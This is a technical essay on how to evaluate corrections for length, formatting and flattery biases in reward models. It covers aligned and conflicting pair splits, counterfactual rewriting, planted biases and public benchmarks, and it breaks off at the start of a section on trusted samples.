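Calculating the ratio that compares the chosen setting with the best one requires group labels in the test set, so a team without them can't do this for its own data. A low ratio also doesn't mean a method is good. Uncorrected training had ratios between 1.00 and 1.12 because none of its settings did much better than the chosen one.

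An earlier method replaces the missing labels with the predictions of a deliberately biased model. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) take a network that has learned from unlabelled images, leave it unchanged, and train a simple classifier on top of it with the biased labels. The classifier is simple enough that it tends to learn the shortcut without memorising the exceptions.

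They then sort the validation images into K² groups by true class and the biased model's prediction, where K is the number of classes. They calculate each candidate model's accuracy within every group and take the plain average. Images on which the shortcut fails are rare, but most of them fall into the groups where the biased model is wrong, and the average gives these groups the same weight as the large groups where it is right.

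On one set of altered photographs, this score had a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy on a balanced test set. Training the whole biased model on the labels reduced the correlation to 0.69. A model trained this way may fit all of its training data, including the exceptions, and the score then becomes ordinary accuracy. In a test on hair colour in celebrity photographs, where it was linked to gender, the full method reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.5%, compared with 47.2% for ordinary training. A rival method that used group labels to choose its settings reached 88.1%.

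The order of the two responses in a preference pair is arbitrary, so an evaluator needs only to separate pairs where the biased model agrees with the label from pairs where it doesn't. If the biased model always picks the longer answer, A gets a balanced score of 73.1% and B gets 76.9%, so the team correctly chooses B. But the scores would be the same if every label were right and the correction had done damage, which would also fit these data.

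Tsirigotis and colleagues assume that the labels are correct and that the shortcut is unrelated to the correct answer in the data the model will be judged on. For preference pairs where the shortcut is length, the second assumption means that the longer answer is better only half the time. The balanced score also magnifies label noise, because carelessly labelled pairs are more likely to end up in the smaller group, where each pair has more weight.

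Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried to avoid the choice with a correction that adds no settings to ordinary training. They record the model's error on every training image throughout a first training run and use these records to divide each class into two clusters. They then copy images from the smaller cluster until the two are the same size, and train a new model on the resulting data. On Waterbirds, this raised the share of training images that contradict the shortcut from 5% to 66%, and worst-group accuracy from 44.9% to 55.9%.

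The method has no settings to choose, so its price of unawareness is 1 by definition, but using it can mean giving up a better result. On a reduced set of celebrity photographs, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 40%. Learning from Failure, a rival correction, also reached 40% when its setting was chosen by ordinary accuracy, but its price of unawareness was 1.68, which implies that its best setting would have reached about 67%.

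## Splitting held-out preference data by the suspected bias

An evaluator who suspects a length bias can use a character count, rather than a deliberately biased model, to sort the held-out pairs into groups. Scoring each group separately then shows where a correction increased agreement with the labels and where it reduced it.

### Aligned, conflicting and matched pairs

The procedure has four steps:

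1. Measure the cue in both responses of every held-out pair, for example by counting characters.
2. Call a pair aligned if the preferred response has more of the cue, conflicting if it has less, and matched if the two responses differ by less than a small margin, such as 10%. Fix the margin before looking at any scores.
3. Calculate how often each reward model agrees with the labels in each part.
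4. Compare the gain on conflicting pairs with the loss on aligned pairs.

In the invented example, annotators picked the longer answer in 65 of every 100 pairs, so 65 are aligned and 35 are conflicting. Suppose the team also trains reward model C with a much stronger length correction. C is right on 65% of the pairs where the longer answer is truly better and 95% of those where the shorter one is. C has overcorrected, and its true accuracy is 80%, the same as A's.

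| | Aligned pairs | Conflicting pairs | Average of the two parts | All pairs | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 81.2% | 65% | 73.1% | 75.5% | 80% |
| B, corrected | 68.8% | 85% | 76.9% | 74.5% | 85% |
| C, overcorrected | 51.2% | 95% | 73.1% | 66.5% | 80% |

Of the 65 aligned pairs, 50 have correct labels and 15 have wrong ones. A agrees with 95% of the correct labels and 35% of the wrong ones, where it makes the same mistake as the annotators. In total, it agrees with 52.75 of the 65 labels, or 81.2%. The conflicting pairs all have correct labels because these annotators never wrongly prefer a shorter answer.

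C looks best on conflicting pairs alone, but a rule that always picked the shorter answer would score 100% on them, so a team that reports only these pairs can't detect overcorrection. The comparison in the fourth step shows that going from A to B gains 20 points on conflicting pairs and loses about 12 on aligned ones, while going from B to C gains 10 and loses almost 18.

A perfect reward model would score 100% on the conflicting pairs but only 77% on the aligned ones, because 15 of the 65 aligned labels are wrong. A team that strengthened the correction until a model scored equally well on both parts would stop at the half-strength correction from the previous section, which scores about 75% and 77%, and miss the better model, B.

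When two responses are the same length, a per-character penalty takes the same amount off both, so it can't change which one scores higher. A retrained reward model can, and if its agreement with the preference labels falls on these pairs, the correction has probably damaged something other than the preference for length.

### How much of the preference is deserved

Averaging a model's scores on the two parts gives the balanced score from the previous section. It correctly ranks B first and ties A with C. But with label errors like these, it always ranks models as if the longer answer were truly better in half of all pairs.

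Suppose instead that the longer answer is truly better in 70% of pairs, and that annotators still mislabel 30% of the rest. The true accuracies become 86% for A, 85% for B and 74% for C, so A is now the best model. But the average of the two parts still ranks B above A, at 81.0% against 76.6%. Ordinary agreement ranks the models correctly in this case, though it exaggerates A's lead. Any choice of weights assumes something about how much of the annotators' preference for longer answers is justified.

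The team can state that assumption openly instead of hiding it in the weights. Let u be the share of all pairs in which annotators wrongly picked the longer answer, and let c be a model's accuracy on conflicting pairs. If annotators make no other errors, and the model's mistakes are independent of theirs, the model is also right on a fraction c of the mislabelled pairs. Correcting those labels would turn uc misses into matches and u(1 − c) matches into misses, so

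true accuracy = agreement + u(2c − 1)

In the original example, each percentage point of mislabelled pairs adds 0.3 points to A, 0.7 to B and 0.9 to C. A leads B by one point in agreement, so B overtakes it once annotators have mislabelled more than 2.5% of all pairs. C would overtake B only above 40%, which is impossible under the same assumptions because beyond about 19% A would have to be right on more than 100% of the longer-better pairs. The team can therefore reject C without knowing u, but it needs outside evidence to choose between A and B.

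B overtakes A even sooner if A shares the annotators' mistakes. Annotators who sometimes wrongly prefer short answers would push the other way.

### Corrections that trade one part for the other

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) contains the clearest published use of such a split. Its method, CIRM, looks for neurons in a reward model whose activity rises or falls with a cue, and replaces each one's activation with its median. The paper applies CIRM to five cues at once: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt's wording, exclamation marks and bold text.

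They scored the aligned and conflicting pairs of *RewardBench* (2024), a public benchmark of prompts with one chosen and one rejected response. They also used *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether reward models notice subtle errors despite differences in style. The better response has the more elaborate style in its Easy pairs and the plainer style in its Hard pairs. The table gives the results for the reward model FsfairX. The regression method, by Huang and colleagues, subtracts the typical score at each length.

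| Correction | Aligned by length | Conflicting by length | Easy | Hard | *RM-Bench* overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.14% | 77.93% | 88.43% | 49.82% | 71.33% |
| Length penalty | 93.45% | 85.12% | 82.39% | 59.55% | 73.02% |
| Regression | 93.45% | 85.95% | 59.64% | 80.07% | 71.28% |
| CIRM | 95.25% | 78.02% | 88.95% | 49.04% | 71.24% |

Shinoda and colleagues criticise the length penalty and the regression for trading accuracy on one part for accuracy on the other, and note that CIRM avoids this. But the penalty's trade on the length split was a good one, since it lost 1.7 points and gained 7.2. CIRM avoided a trade for FsfairX mainly by changing very little. Its gains of about 0.1 points on each part amount to at most two or three pairs. It did somewhat more for a second reward model, GRM, raising accuracy on the Hard part from 45.7% to 47.6% while lowering it by half a point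 on the Easy part.

An overall score isn't enough to evaluate debiasing. The regression left FsfairX's overall accuracy on *RM-Bench* almost unchanged but reversed its bias, so that the model went from being much more accurate on the Easy part to being much more accurate on the Hard part. Similarly, A and C in the invented example have equal averages but opposite biases.

CIRM failed on paragraph count. Accuracy on the conflicting pairs, in which the preferred response has fewer paragraphs, fell from 75.6% to 74.9% for FsfairX and from 90.7% to 89.6% for GRM. Accuracy on the aligned pairs rose for both. This pattern is consistent with a stronger bias toward paragraphs. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the interventions for different cues may interfere with one another. The plain length penalty, which ignores paragraphs, raised FsfairX's accuracy on the same conflicting pairs to 86.6%,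 probably because longer answers tend to have more paragraphs. Evaluators should therefore repeat the split for several cues, including some that the correction did not target.

When a cue is rare, the split can leave too few pairs to judge a model's bias. Every model in the study scored either 100% or 66.67% on the pairs in which the preferred response had less bold text, which suggests there were only about three such pairs. Shinoda's group chose CIRM's settings on 500 pairs drawn at random from *RewardBench* and tested on the remaining pairs, so the test shows little about how well those settings would work on other data.

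### Deleting the biased pairs

Once a team has sorted its training data, it could delete the pairs in which the cue seems to have decided the label. Li and colleagues compared this with DIR, their method of penalising information about the cue during training. They added pairs with false labels favouring bold text and lists to the preference data. An ordinary reward model trained on these data gave the bold version of an otherwise identical response the higher score 89% of the time, and the list version 92.5% of the time.

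Deleting the format-biased pairs brought these figures down to 49% and 52.5%, close to the ideal of 50%, but accuracy fell by 3.7 to 7.6 points on all four parts of *RewardBench*. DIR also brought both preferences close to 50%, and it raised accuracy by 6.5 to 8.7 points on three parts and lowered it by 5.3 points on the fourth. A team that measured only the preference for formatting would have rated the two corrections about equally.

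The added pairs made up only about 2% of the data, so losing them can hardly explain such a drop in accuracy. More likely, accuracy fell because the deletion also removed many sound pairs that happened to contain formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), whose protocol Li's group followed, report in *From Lists to Emojis* that this kind of filtering discards a substantial part of the training data and produces a weaker reward model. It didn't fully remove the bias in their experiment either, since the model trained on the filtered data still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time.

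DIR's effect on length was more modest. On *RM-Bench*, the correlation between score and length was 0.533 for an ordinary reward model and 0.468 for DIR, the lowest of the methods compared. In this experiment's training data, preferred responses averaged 623 tokens (words or pieces of words) and rejected ones 707, counting the prompt. Comparing these averages would therefore not have predicted that longer responses would tend to score higher.

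In another experiment, which used data contaminated with a flattering phrase, DIR's length correction raised accuracy on the Hard part of *RM-Bench* from 39.9% to 44.3% and lowered accuracy on the Easy part by only 0.4 points. These results are better evidence than the correlation, because the correlation would also fall if a correction made the model ignore useful detail.

### Prompts that call for length

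In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that a correction for length bias should depend on the prompt. They use examples like a request to explain something to a five-year-old, which may need a long answer, and a question about what makes garlic spicy, which may need only a sentence. Their method, ALBM, trains one output of the reward model to score quality and another to score length. A third output, computed from the prompt, sets how much of the length score to add back.

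They tested it on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. One rival correction balances the training data so that longer and shorter responses win equally often at a given difference in length. The other, Odin, also separates length from quality but discards the length score.

| Correction | Aligned pairs | Conflicting pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 35.8% | 62.2% |
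| Balanced data | 55.7% | 62.8% | 59.1% |
| Odin | 54.9% | 61.0% | 57.9% |
| ALBM | 69.5% | 53.5% | 63.2% |

Bu and colleagues call the aligned pairs "length-sensitive" and the conflicting ones "length-neutral", and conclude that the older methods overcorrect. But they sorted the pairs by whether the preferred response was longer, not by what the prompt asked for. A pair therefore counts as length-sensitive even if the prompt was a simple question and the annotator overrated a padded answer. Accuracy may
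 have dropped from 80.6% to about 55% partly because the older methods don't repeat such errors.

The formula for true accuracy gives a fairer comparison. Under its assumptions, balancing the data beats no correction once annotators have wrongly picked the longer answer in about 6% of all pairs, and beats ALBM only beyond about 22%. ALBM beats the uncorrected model whatever that percentage is, because it has higher overall agreement and is more accurate on conflicting pairs.

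That result didn't hold with two other base models or on a set of technical questions, where ALBM agreed with the labels less often than the uncorrected model did, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. It still did better than both older corrections in each case. These tests weren't split by the suspected bias, so it's unclear whether agreement fell because the correction damaged the model or because the model repeated fewer of the labels' mistakes.

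Bu and colleagues also compared categories of question, using posts from forums on academia, cooking, baking and law. They lengthened the preferred answer and shortened the other, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. Human ratings rose more strongly with length in some forums than in others, and ALBM's dependence on length matched these differences more closely than Odin's did. This comes closer to testing whether the correction responds to the prompt. However, the human ratings may contain more length bias in some forums than in others, and a method that copied those differences would also do well.

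A team can improve on the split by classifying prompts before anyone sees the responses or labels, for example by whether they ask for a detailed explanation or a single fact. It can then compare aligned and conflicting pairs within each class. If a correction lowers accuracy on aligned pairs mainly for prompts that ask for detail, overcorrection is the more likely explanation. If accuracy falls mainly on single-fact prompts, the labels are more suspect.

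### Matching lengths and adjusting for them

The same problem arises when a judge compares whole language models. In AlpacaEval, a widely used test, a GPT-4 model compares the tested model's answers to 805 instructions against reference answers. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the tested model wins. Longer answers tend to win more often.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, match answers by length before comparing them. For AdapAlpaca, they generated five reference answers to each instruction, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge then compares each tested answer with the reference from the same band.

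They tried this on answers from a single GPT-4 model told to be either concise or detailed. With the ordinary references, the concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons and the detailed ones 65.8%. With matched references, they won 28.4% and 55.4%, so the gap shrank from about 50 points to 27. The bands are wide enough that a 390-word answer can still face a 210-word one, and some of the remaining gap may also reflect real differences in quality.

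Matching also reduced the apparent benefit of training on preferences. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of the Tülu 2 model before and after direct preference optimisation, which lengthened the answers by roughly 40%. With matching, the gain in win rate fell from 4.7 to 3.2 points for the smallest model and from 8.3 to 7.0 for the largest. Most of the gain remained, although the two tests use different reference answers, so the gains aren't strictly comparable.

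A length-matched win rate can't show whether an answer has the right length. A model that wrote 900 words in reply to every question would be compared with 900-word references, and could win because its padding was better than theirs. Matching also gives a model no credit for writing a longer answer when one is useful. Forcing a reference answer to a set length may also change its quality, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

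Regression instead adjusts for length after the judge has compared the responses. For AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, the evaluator fits an equation that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length, then removes the length term and recalculates the win rate. This uses all the existing comparisons and needs no new reference answers, but the equation must correctly separate length from quality.

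Hu and colleagues consider this adjustment unreliable because the concise answers had a length-controlled win rate of 35.2%, while human judges preferred them in 10.8% of the ordinary comparisons. But the human figure includes any bias people have toward length, so a successful adjustment would differ from it. GPT-4 and the human judges came within about a point of each other when the answers were similar in length, but this does not show that either is right about length.

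Huang and colleagues applied their regression to 33 reward models on *RewardBench*. It cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty per character cut it only to 0.21 and left models scoring shorter answers higher, since the same penalty is large for a model with a narrow range of scores and small for one with a wide range. Combining the penalty with the regression raised accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, and no model lost more than about one point.

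The near-zero correlation is weak evidence, because Huang's group estimated the length trend from the same 5,970 responses on which they measured the result. The gain in accuracy is more informative, to the extent that the benchmark's labels are right, but it also depends on the benchmark's mix of pairs. If the shorter response is correct in most pairs, a correction that favours short answers will raise the overall score even if it is too strong.

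### What public benchmarks add

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes benchmarks that test correctness from those that test agreement with people or AI judges. If those people or judges also overrate length, A will beat B on the benchmark for the same reason it does on the team's own held-out pairs, so winning on several such benchmarks would add little evidence that A is better.

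According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), many pairs in the original *RewardBench* come from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, an older chat benchmark, though *RewardBench*'s builders checked the labels by hand. *RewardBench* also contains pairs of correct and faulty code, where a long explanation can't make the faulty program work. An evaluator should report results on such parts separately from results on the chat pairs.

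The newer benchmark by Malik and colleagues has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In most of its six domains, a reward model must pick one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The way its builders established the correct answer varies by domain:

- For precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u", a program checks whether each response complies.
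- For mathematics, they took the majority answer among many responses and then checked every item by hand.
- For factual accuracy, two AI judges had to agree, with people checking only a sample.
- For staying on topic, they altered the prompt to produce the wrong responses, and checked the method but not every item.

The program's results don't depend on anyone's preference for long answers. The two AI judges may share a bias, so the factual domain is weaker evidence about whether a length correction works. In mid-2025 the best reward model scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions, low enough for scores on precise instructions to still distinguish between models.

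The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap in score between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A bonus for length would widen that spread whenever the correct answers differ in length, even if the top-scoring answer stayed the same.

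*RM-Bench* is already split by style, with Easy and Hard parts that correspond to aligned and conflicting pairs. It tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024 and found that even the best struggled to beat chance when style favoured the wrong response. An evaluator can create a similar split in *RewardBench 2* by separating the prompts whose longest response is correct from those whose longest response is wrong.

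Correct labels remove u from the calculation, but the proportion of prompts on which the longer response is better may still differ between the benchmark and users' prompts. Suppose the labels in the invented example were all correct and the benchmark contained equal numbers of longer-better and shorter-better pairs. B would then beat A by five points on the benchmark, but A would be better by one point for a team whose users need the longer answer 70% of the time.

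## Building tests whose right answer is known

A team that can't rely on preference labels or public benchmarks can build a test for which it already knows how a good reward model should behave. It can rewrite a response so that only the cue changes and check whether the score changes too. It can also add a bias of known size to training data that seem sound, apply the correction, and measure how much of the damage the correction repairs.

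### Rewriting a response twice

A counterfactual pair consists of two versions of one response that differ, as far as possible, only in the cue. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses in existing data doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the long ones may also be more accurate or better organised. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, therefore define the effect of a cue as

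effect = average of (score with the cue − score without it, everything else unchanged)

A language model can write the missing versions cheaply. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60. But GPT-4o also makes unrequested changes, and it nearly always corrects typos. In one example, it was asked only to change whether a review began with a vowel, but it also corrected typos throughout, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6.

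Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting the response twice. To measure the effect of length on a long response, the evaluator has the model shorten it, then lengthen the shortened version, and compares the scores of the two rewrites. Suppose that length adds 0.5 points, and that the original has typos, which the first rewrite corrects, adding 2 points. Relative to a short response with typos, the original scores 0.5, the shortened version 2 and the lengthened one 2.5. Subtracting the shortened version's score from the original's gives −1.5, which wrongly suggests that length lowers the score. Both rewrites are free of typos, so the difference between their scores is the correct 0.5.

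For a response that was originally short, the order is reversed. The evaluator should report the two groups separately, because shortening long responses may change the score by a different amount than lengthening short ones.

The cancellation assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the cue. The first assumption is doubtful for length. A rewriter may add a useful example when it lengthens an answer and remove it when it shortens the answer again. The estimate would then count the value of the example as an effect of length.

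To test the method, Reber's group put typos only into reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score, so the true effect of starting with a vowel was close to zero. As the share of misspelled words rose, the estimates from the comparison of averages and the single rewrite became more negative, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero. A team can run a similar check without knowing the true effect by resampling its data to strengthen the cue's correlation with something else. If the estimate shifts, the unwanted changes aren't cancelling out. Even a stable estimate could still be wrong by a constant amount, for instance because of those useful examples.

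On several leading reward models, double rewriting gave much smaller estimates of length's effect than comparing averages did. It also changed the assessment of a published correction, *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024), which adapted the reward model FsfairX by training it on pairs in which the wrong response had qualities that AI judges tend to like. According to Reber and colleagues, this training reduced length bias less than it first appeared to, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

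Park and colleagues built a test of 80 cases covering six biases by hand, editing each case until they all agreed which response was correct. For every bias except length, they kept the longer response under twice the length of the shorter one, because a judge's accuracy had dropped beyond that point. Careful editing avoids a rewriter's side effects, but with about 13 cases per bias, a single case changes the score for that bias by seven or eight percentage points.

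### Skew, and whether people are the right target

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to test four reward models on length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. It reports skew, the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the version with more of the cue, and miscalibration, the share in which the model disagrees with the majority of three people.

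Their correction adds training pairs in which the rejected response has been rewritten to contain the cue. Training on such pairs for length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the skew toward longer versions from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people. The average score on *RewardBench* fell by about 0.9%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the human rate as the target. This makes more sense than aiming at 50%, because rewriters rarely add pure padding. In the paper's example, the longer version of an answer about exercise adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a remark about stress hormones. Someone has to judge whether such additions are worth the extra words. People preferred the shorter version in about two thirds of the pairs, so these annotators did not generally favor longer responses. Padding may be easier to notice when the responses differ in little else.

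However, the human rate for length is imprecise, with a margin of error of about ten points, because it rests on only about 90 pairs with a clear majority. The annotators also agreed little with one another. Counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, their average agreement was 71.9%. Three people tossing coins would average 75%, or slightly less if they sometimes declared a tie, as these annotators could. The votes therefore show an overall preference for the shorter versions but contain little information about which pairs are exceptions.

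That may explain why miscalibration for length fell by only 3.6 points when skew fell by 15. Training on the length pairs alone gave similar results, with a 95% confidence interval of −17.8 to +11.0 points for the change in miscalibration. The two measures can also diverge for a worse reason, which is that a reward model can prefer the longer version as often as people do but in different pairs. If each preferred it in 34 of 100 pairs, with no overlap, their skews would be the same but they would disagree on 68 pairs.

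For flattery, the human rate is harder to defend as a target, because a team that regards flattery as a fault would want the reward model to choose the more flattering version less often than people do. People chose it about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often even before the correction. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore call the further drop after training an overcorrection.

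Skew also ignores the size of the score difference. A reward model that gave every longer version an extra hundredth of a point would have a skew of 100% but would have little effect on a policy unless the penalty for drifting was very weak. One that added three points to half of the longer versions and took a tenth of a point off the rest would have a skew of 50% and do far more harm. Evaluators should report the average score difference alongside the skew.

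### Arithmetic answers of different lengths

With arithmetic problems, the evaluator can use the known correct answer as the target instead of human judgments. Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model attempt each problem in a school mathematics set 100 times, then kept one correct and one incorrect solution for each, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The evaluator counts how often the reward model scores the concise correct solution above the incorrect one, then does the same for the verbose correct solution. If length alone has no influence, the two rates should be equal.

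An older reward model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance at choosing the correct solution when it was concise, but usually chose it when it was verbose. A test with only verbose correct solutions would have made this model look good at arithmetic. The newer models that penalised length did better when the correct solution was concise.

The Llama model rewrote each solution only once to expand it, so any other changes it made also count as effects of length. The triplets also contain no long incorrect solution. Adding one would let the team also test pairs in which the correct solution is shorter. If the three invented reward models behaved on such problems as they do on ordinary pairs, A would do better when the correct answer was longer, C would do better when it was shorter, and B would do equally well in both cases. The team could then tell B's correction from C's overcorrection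 without preference labels.

Some cues can be added without a rewriter. Fein and colleagues put a fixed phrase expressing doubt in front of correct answers, and the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. To test for agreement with the user, they selected questions that each reward model answered correctly without help, then added a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the models preferred the answer that agreed with it between 24% and 63% of the time.

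They also included correct suggestions, which a good model should always agree with. Removing a direction from the network's activations had worked for length, but here it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with correct ones or causing some other loss. A test that used only wrong suggestions would have missed any drop in agreement with correct ones.

### Cues that nobody has named

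All of these tests require the evaluator to suspect a particular cue. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to propose cues. They give it a prompt and two responses, along with which one the reward model scored higher, and it describes features that might account for the difference. They then check each feature by adding it to the lower-scored response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scored response, which should lower its score.

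Requiring both changes partly protects against the rewriter's side effects. If the rewriter improves every text it rewrites, the first check will pass for the wrong reason, but the second will tend to fail. Random changes in score could still pass both checks about a quarter of the time.

For FsfairX, 36% of the features proposed by GPT-4o passed both checks. He and colleagues then trained smaller models to favour the kinds of explanation that had passed, and the best reached 48%. Across three reward models, the trained explainers' pass rates ranged from 38% to 48%. More than half of the proposals still failed, so an evaluator should treat them as hypotheses and check each one on fresh pairs.

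Passing the checks shows that a feature affects the score, but not that it shouldn't, since clear reasoning would also pass. He and colleagues select the features that seem unrelated to quality, write them into rejected responses and train the reward model on the resulting pairs. This selection again requires deciding how much influence a feature should have. The method can also miss a feature that rarely differs between the responses in a pair.

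### Planting a bias of known size

Counterfactual pairs measure how a reward model responds to a cue. To test whether a correction repairs the damage done by biased training data, a team can plant a bias, as Legast and colleagues did in student records:

1. Take data that seem free of the bias and set aside a test set.
2. Add a bias of known form and size to the training data.
3. Train one model on the original training data, one on the biased data, and one on the biased data with the correction.
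4. Compare all three on the untouched test set.

The share of the damage that the correction repairs is

recovery = (corrected − biased) / (clean − biased)

where each term is the test accuracy of the corresponding model. Suppose a model trained on clean data is right on 90% of pairs, and A, B and C come from data with a planted preference for length. The bias costs A ten points. B recovers half of them, with an accuracy of 85%. C recovers nothing, because at 80% it has exchanged one bias for its opposite.

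Li and colleagues tested their correction, DIR, by planting the phrase "Yes, you are right." in 20%, 40% or 80% of their training pairs. They put it in the preferred response 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. They then measured accuracy on clean pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected response.

In the harshest setting, with the phrase in 80% of pairs and usually in the preferred response, an ordinary reward model scored 86.4% on clean pairs and 79.7% when the phrase was present. The corrected model scored 87.2% and 86.2%, a drop of 1 point instead of 6.7.

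In the setting where the phrase appeared equally often in preferred and rejected responses, and in 80% of pairs, the corrected model's accuracy was 86.2% on clean pairs and 90.3% when rejected responses contained the phrase. A model that ignored the phrase should score about the same on both. The higher score suggests that the correction taught the model to penalise the phrase, which helps when only rejected responses contain it. Adding the phrase to preferred responses as well would expose such a penalty.

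A planted bias can also consist of missing examples rather than wrong labels. Tepeli and Gonçalves (2024), in *DCAST*, recommend biasing the training set and testing on the original test set when no unbiased test data are available. They object to the common practice of selecting examples by a single feature, because real selection usually depends on many features. They instead group similar examples within each class and draw most of the training sample from one group. For a sample of 30 per class, they took 27 from one group and a total of 3 from the others.

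On ten of eleven data sets, this reduced accuracy more than random sampling or two other ways of introducing a bias did. One of those, which favours examples close to the average, barely reduced accuracy, probably because it kept 63% of the examples on average. Doing well after such a mild bias is weak evidence that a correction works. For preference data, a team could draw most of its training pairs from one cluster of similar prompts and writing styles, and test on the full range.

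### Correcting the test labels too

A method that corrects training labels might also be used to correct held-out labels, which could then serve as a clean test set. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* by planting bias in nine standard data sets whose original labels they treated as correct. They divided the examples into two groups by one feature. In one version, they gave some members of one group a positive label regardless of their original label. In the other, they also gave some members of the other group a negative label.

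They then applied six methods of correcting labels and trained a simple classifier on each result. To see whether corrected test labels could stand in for the original ones, they corrected the test set by the same method and compared the two scores. The answer depended on the method and the bias:

| Method of correction | Estimated predictive performance on corrected test labels |
|---|---|
| Hybrid | Close to the true value for both kinds of bias |
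| Clustering | Close for the one-sided bias only |
| Ordering-based | Slightly too low |
| Polishing, self-training and Bayesian entropy | Usually too high |

Estimates of unfairness were better. All six methods came close to the value on the original labels, though three slightly underestimated unfairness when there was a lot of planted bias.

If a debiasing method makes the same mistakes in the training and test labels, a model that learns those mistakes can score too high. In an extreme case, a team might relabel every preference pair in favour of the shorter answer. The overcorrected model, C, would then score highest, agreeing with 65% of the test labels, compared with 50% for B and 35% for A. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues needed the original labels, which they had kept, to identify the methods that worked. A team could repeat their comparison by planting a bias in its own data, but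 the result would hold only for that kind of bias.

They also found that restoring labels accurately did not guarantee a better model. The ordering-based method produced the labels closest to the originals, yet the classifier trained on them hardly differed from one trained on the biased labels. One possible reason is that measuring closeness to the original labels also counts labels that were never wrong. In the invented preference data, where 15% of labels are wrong, a method that changed nothing would score 85%. Evaluators should therefore check the trained model as well as the repaired labels.

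### High correlation with badly biased predictions

The choice of measure matters even when the truth is known. Mittag, Zadtootaghaj and colleagues (2021), in *Bias-Aware Loss for Training Image and Speech Quality Prediction Models*, studied ratings of sound quality from different listening experiments. Listeners tend to use the whole scale, so they rate a mediocre recording higher if most of the others are poor. To correct for this, the method fits a separate straight line between the model's predictions and the ratings in each data set, and updates these lines during training.

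For a controlled test, Mittag's group added known amounts of noise to speech recordings and calculated a quality score for each. They divided 320 recordings into four training sets and distorted the scores in three of them. Averaged over 15 runs, the correlation between predicted and true scores on separate recordings was 0.95 after training on undistorted scores, 0.77 after training on distorted scores without the correction, and 0.93 with it. The correction recovered about 89% of the lost correlation.

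When the correction adjusted all four sets in an example run, the predictions became extremely biased but their correlation with the truth stayed high. Correlation measures how closely predictions and true scores follow a rising straight line, regardless of the line's height or steepness. If the true scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, predictions of 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 have a perfect correlation of 1. Scores compressed like this would change the policy, so an evaluator should also measure the error in points.

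Mittag and colleagues reduced the drift by choosing one data set as an anchor. They fitted no line to the anchor, so the predictions had to match its ratings directly, and they estimated the biases of the other sets relative to it. In the experiment, the anchor was the undistorted set. With real ratings, they suggest choosing the set that best matches the conditions in which people will use the model.

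A team with several groups of annotators could use the group it trusts most, such as specialists with clear instructions about padding, as the baseline for its correction. The correction would then estimate how much more each of the other groups rewards length than the baseline group does. Any preference for length in the baseline group would remain after the correction.

### Simple biases and unclean data

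Planted biases are usually easier to remove than real ones. Li and colleagues planted an exact phrase that software can find every time, and their correction used a label showing which response contained it. Real flattery takes many forms, and a team will miss some of them. Two of the three distortions in the speech experiment were linear, the same form the correction fits. A team should plant at least one bias whose form the correction doesn't assume, such as a bonus for length that applies only to technical questions.

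The supposedly clean data may also contain the bias already. Suppose annotators overrated long answers by half a point, and a team that doesn't know this plants another point. A correction that removes one point will look perfect, although it leaves the original half point in place. A better correction that removes all 1.5 points will look like an overcorrection.

A team can partly check a correction for length bias by planting biases of several sizes, including one that favours short answers. A correction that adapts to the data should remove more when the team plants more, whereas a fixed penalty per character subtracts the same amount each time. But this test can't show how much of the original preference for length the correction should have kept.

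Problems with checkable answers avoid this difficulty, because the original labels don't depend on anyone's taste. A team could pair correct and incorrect solutions of varied lengths, mislabel 30% of the pairs in which the incorrect one is longer, and train reward models with and without the correction. This would reproduce the labelling errors of the invented example, and the team would know each model's true accuracy. However, a correction that works on arithmetic may not work as well on tasks judged by taste, such as writing a letter of condolence.

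## Checking a small trusted sample

A team that can't afford an independent test set can often still collect a few hundred careful labels, which may be enough to choose between two reward models. The team needs to label only the pairs on which the models prefer different responses because, as in the paired test, only those pairs contribute to the difference in accuracy.

### Labelling the disagreements

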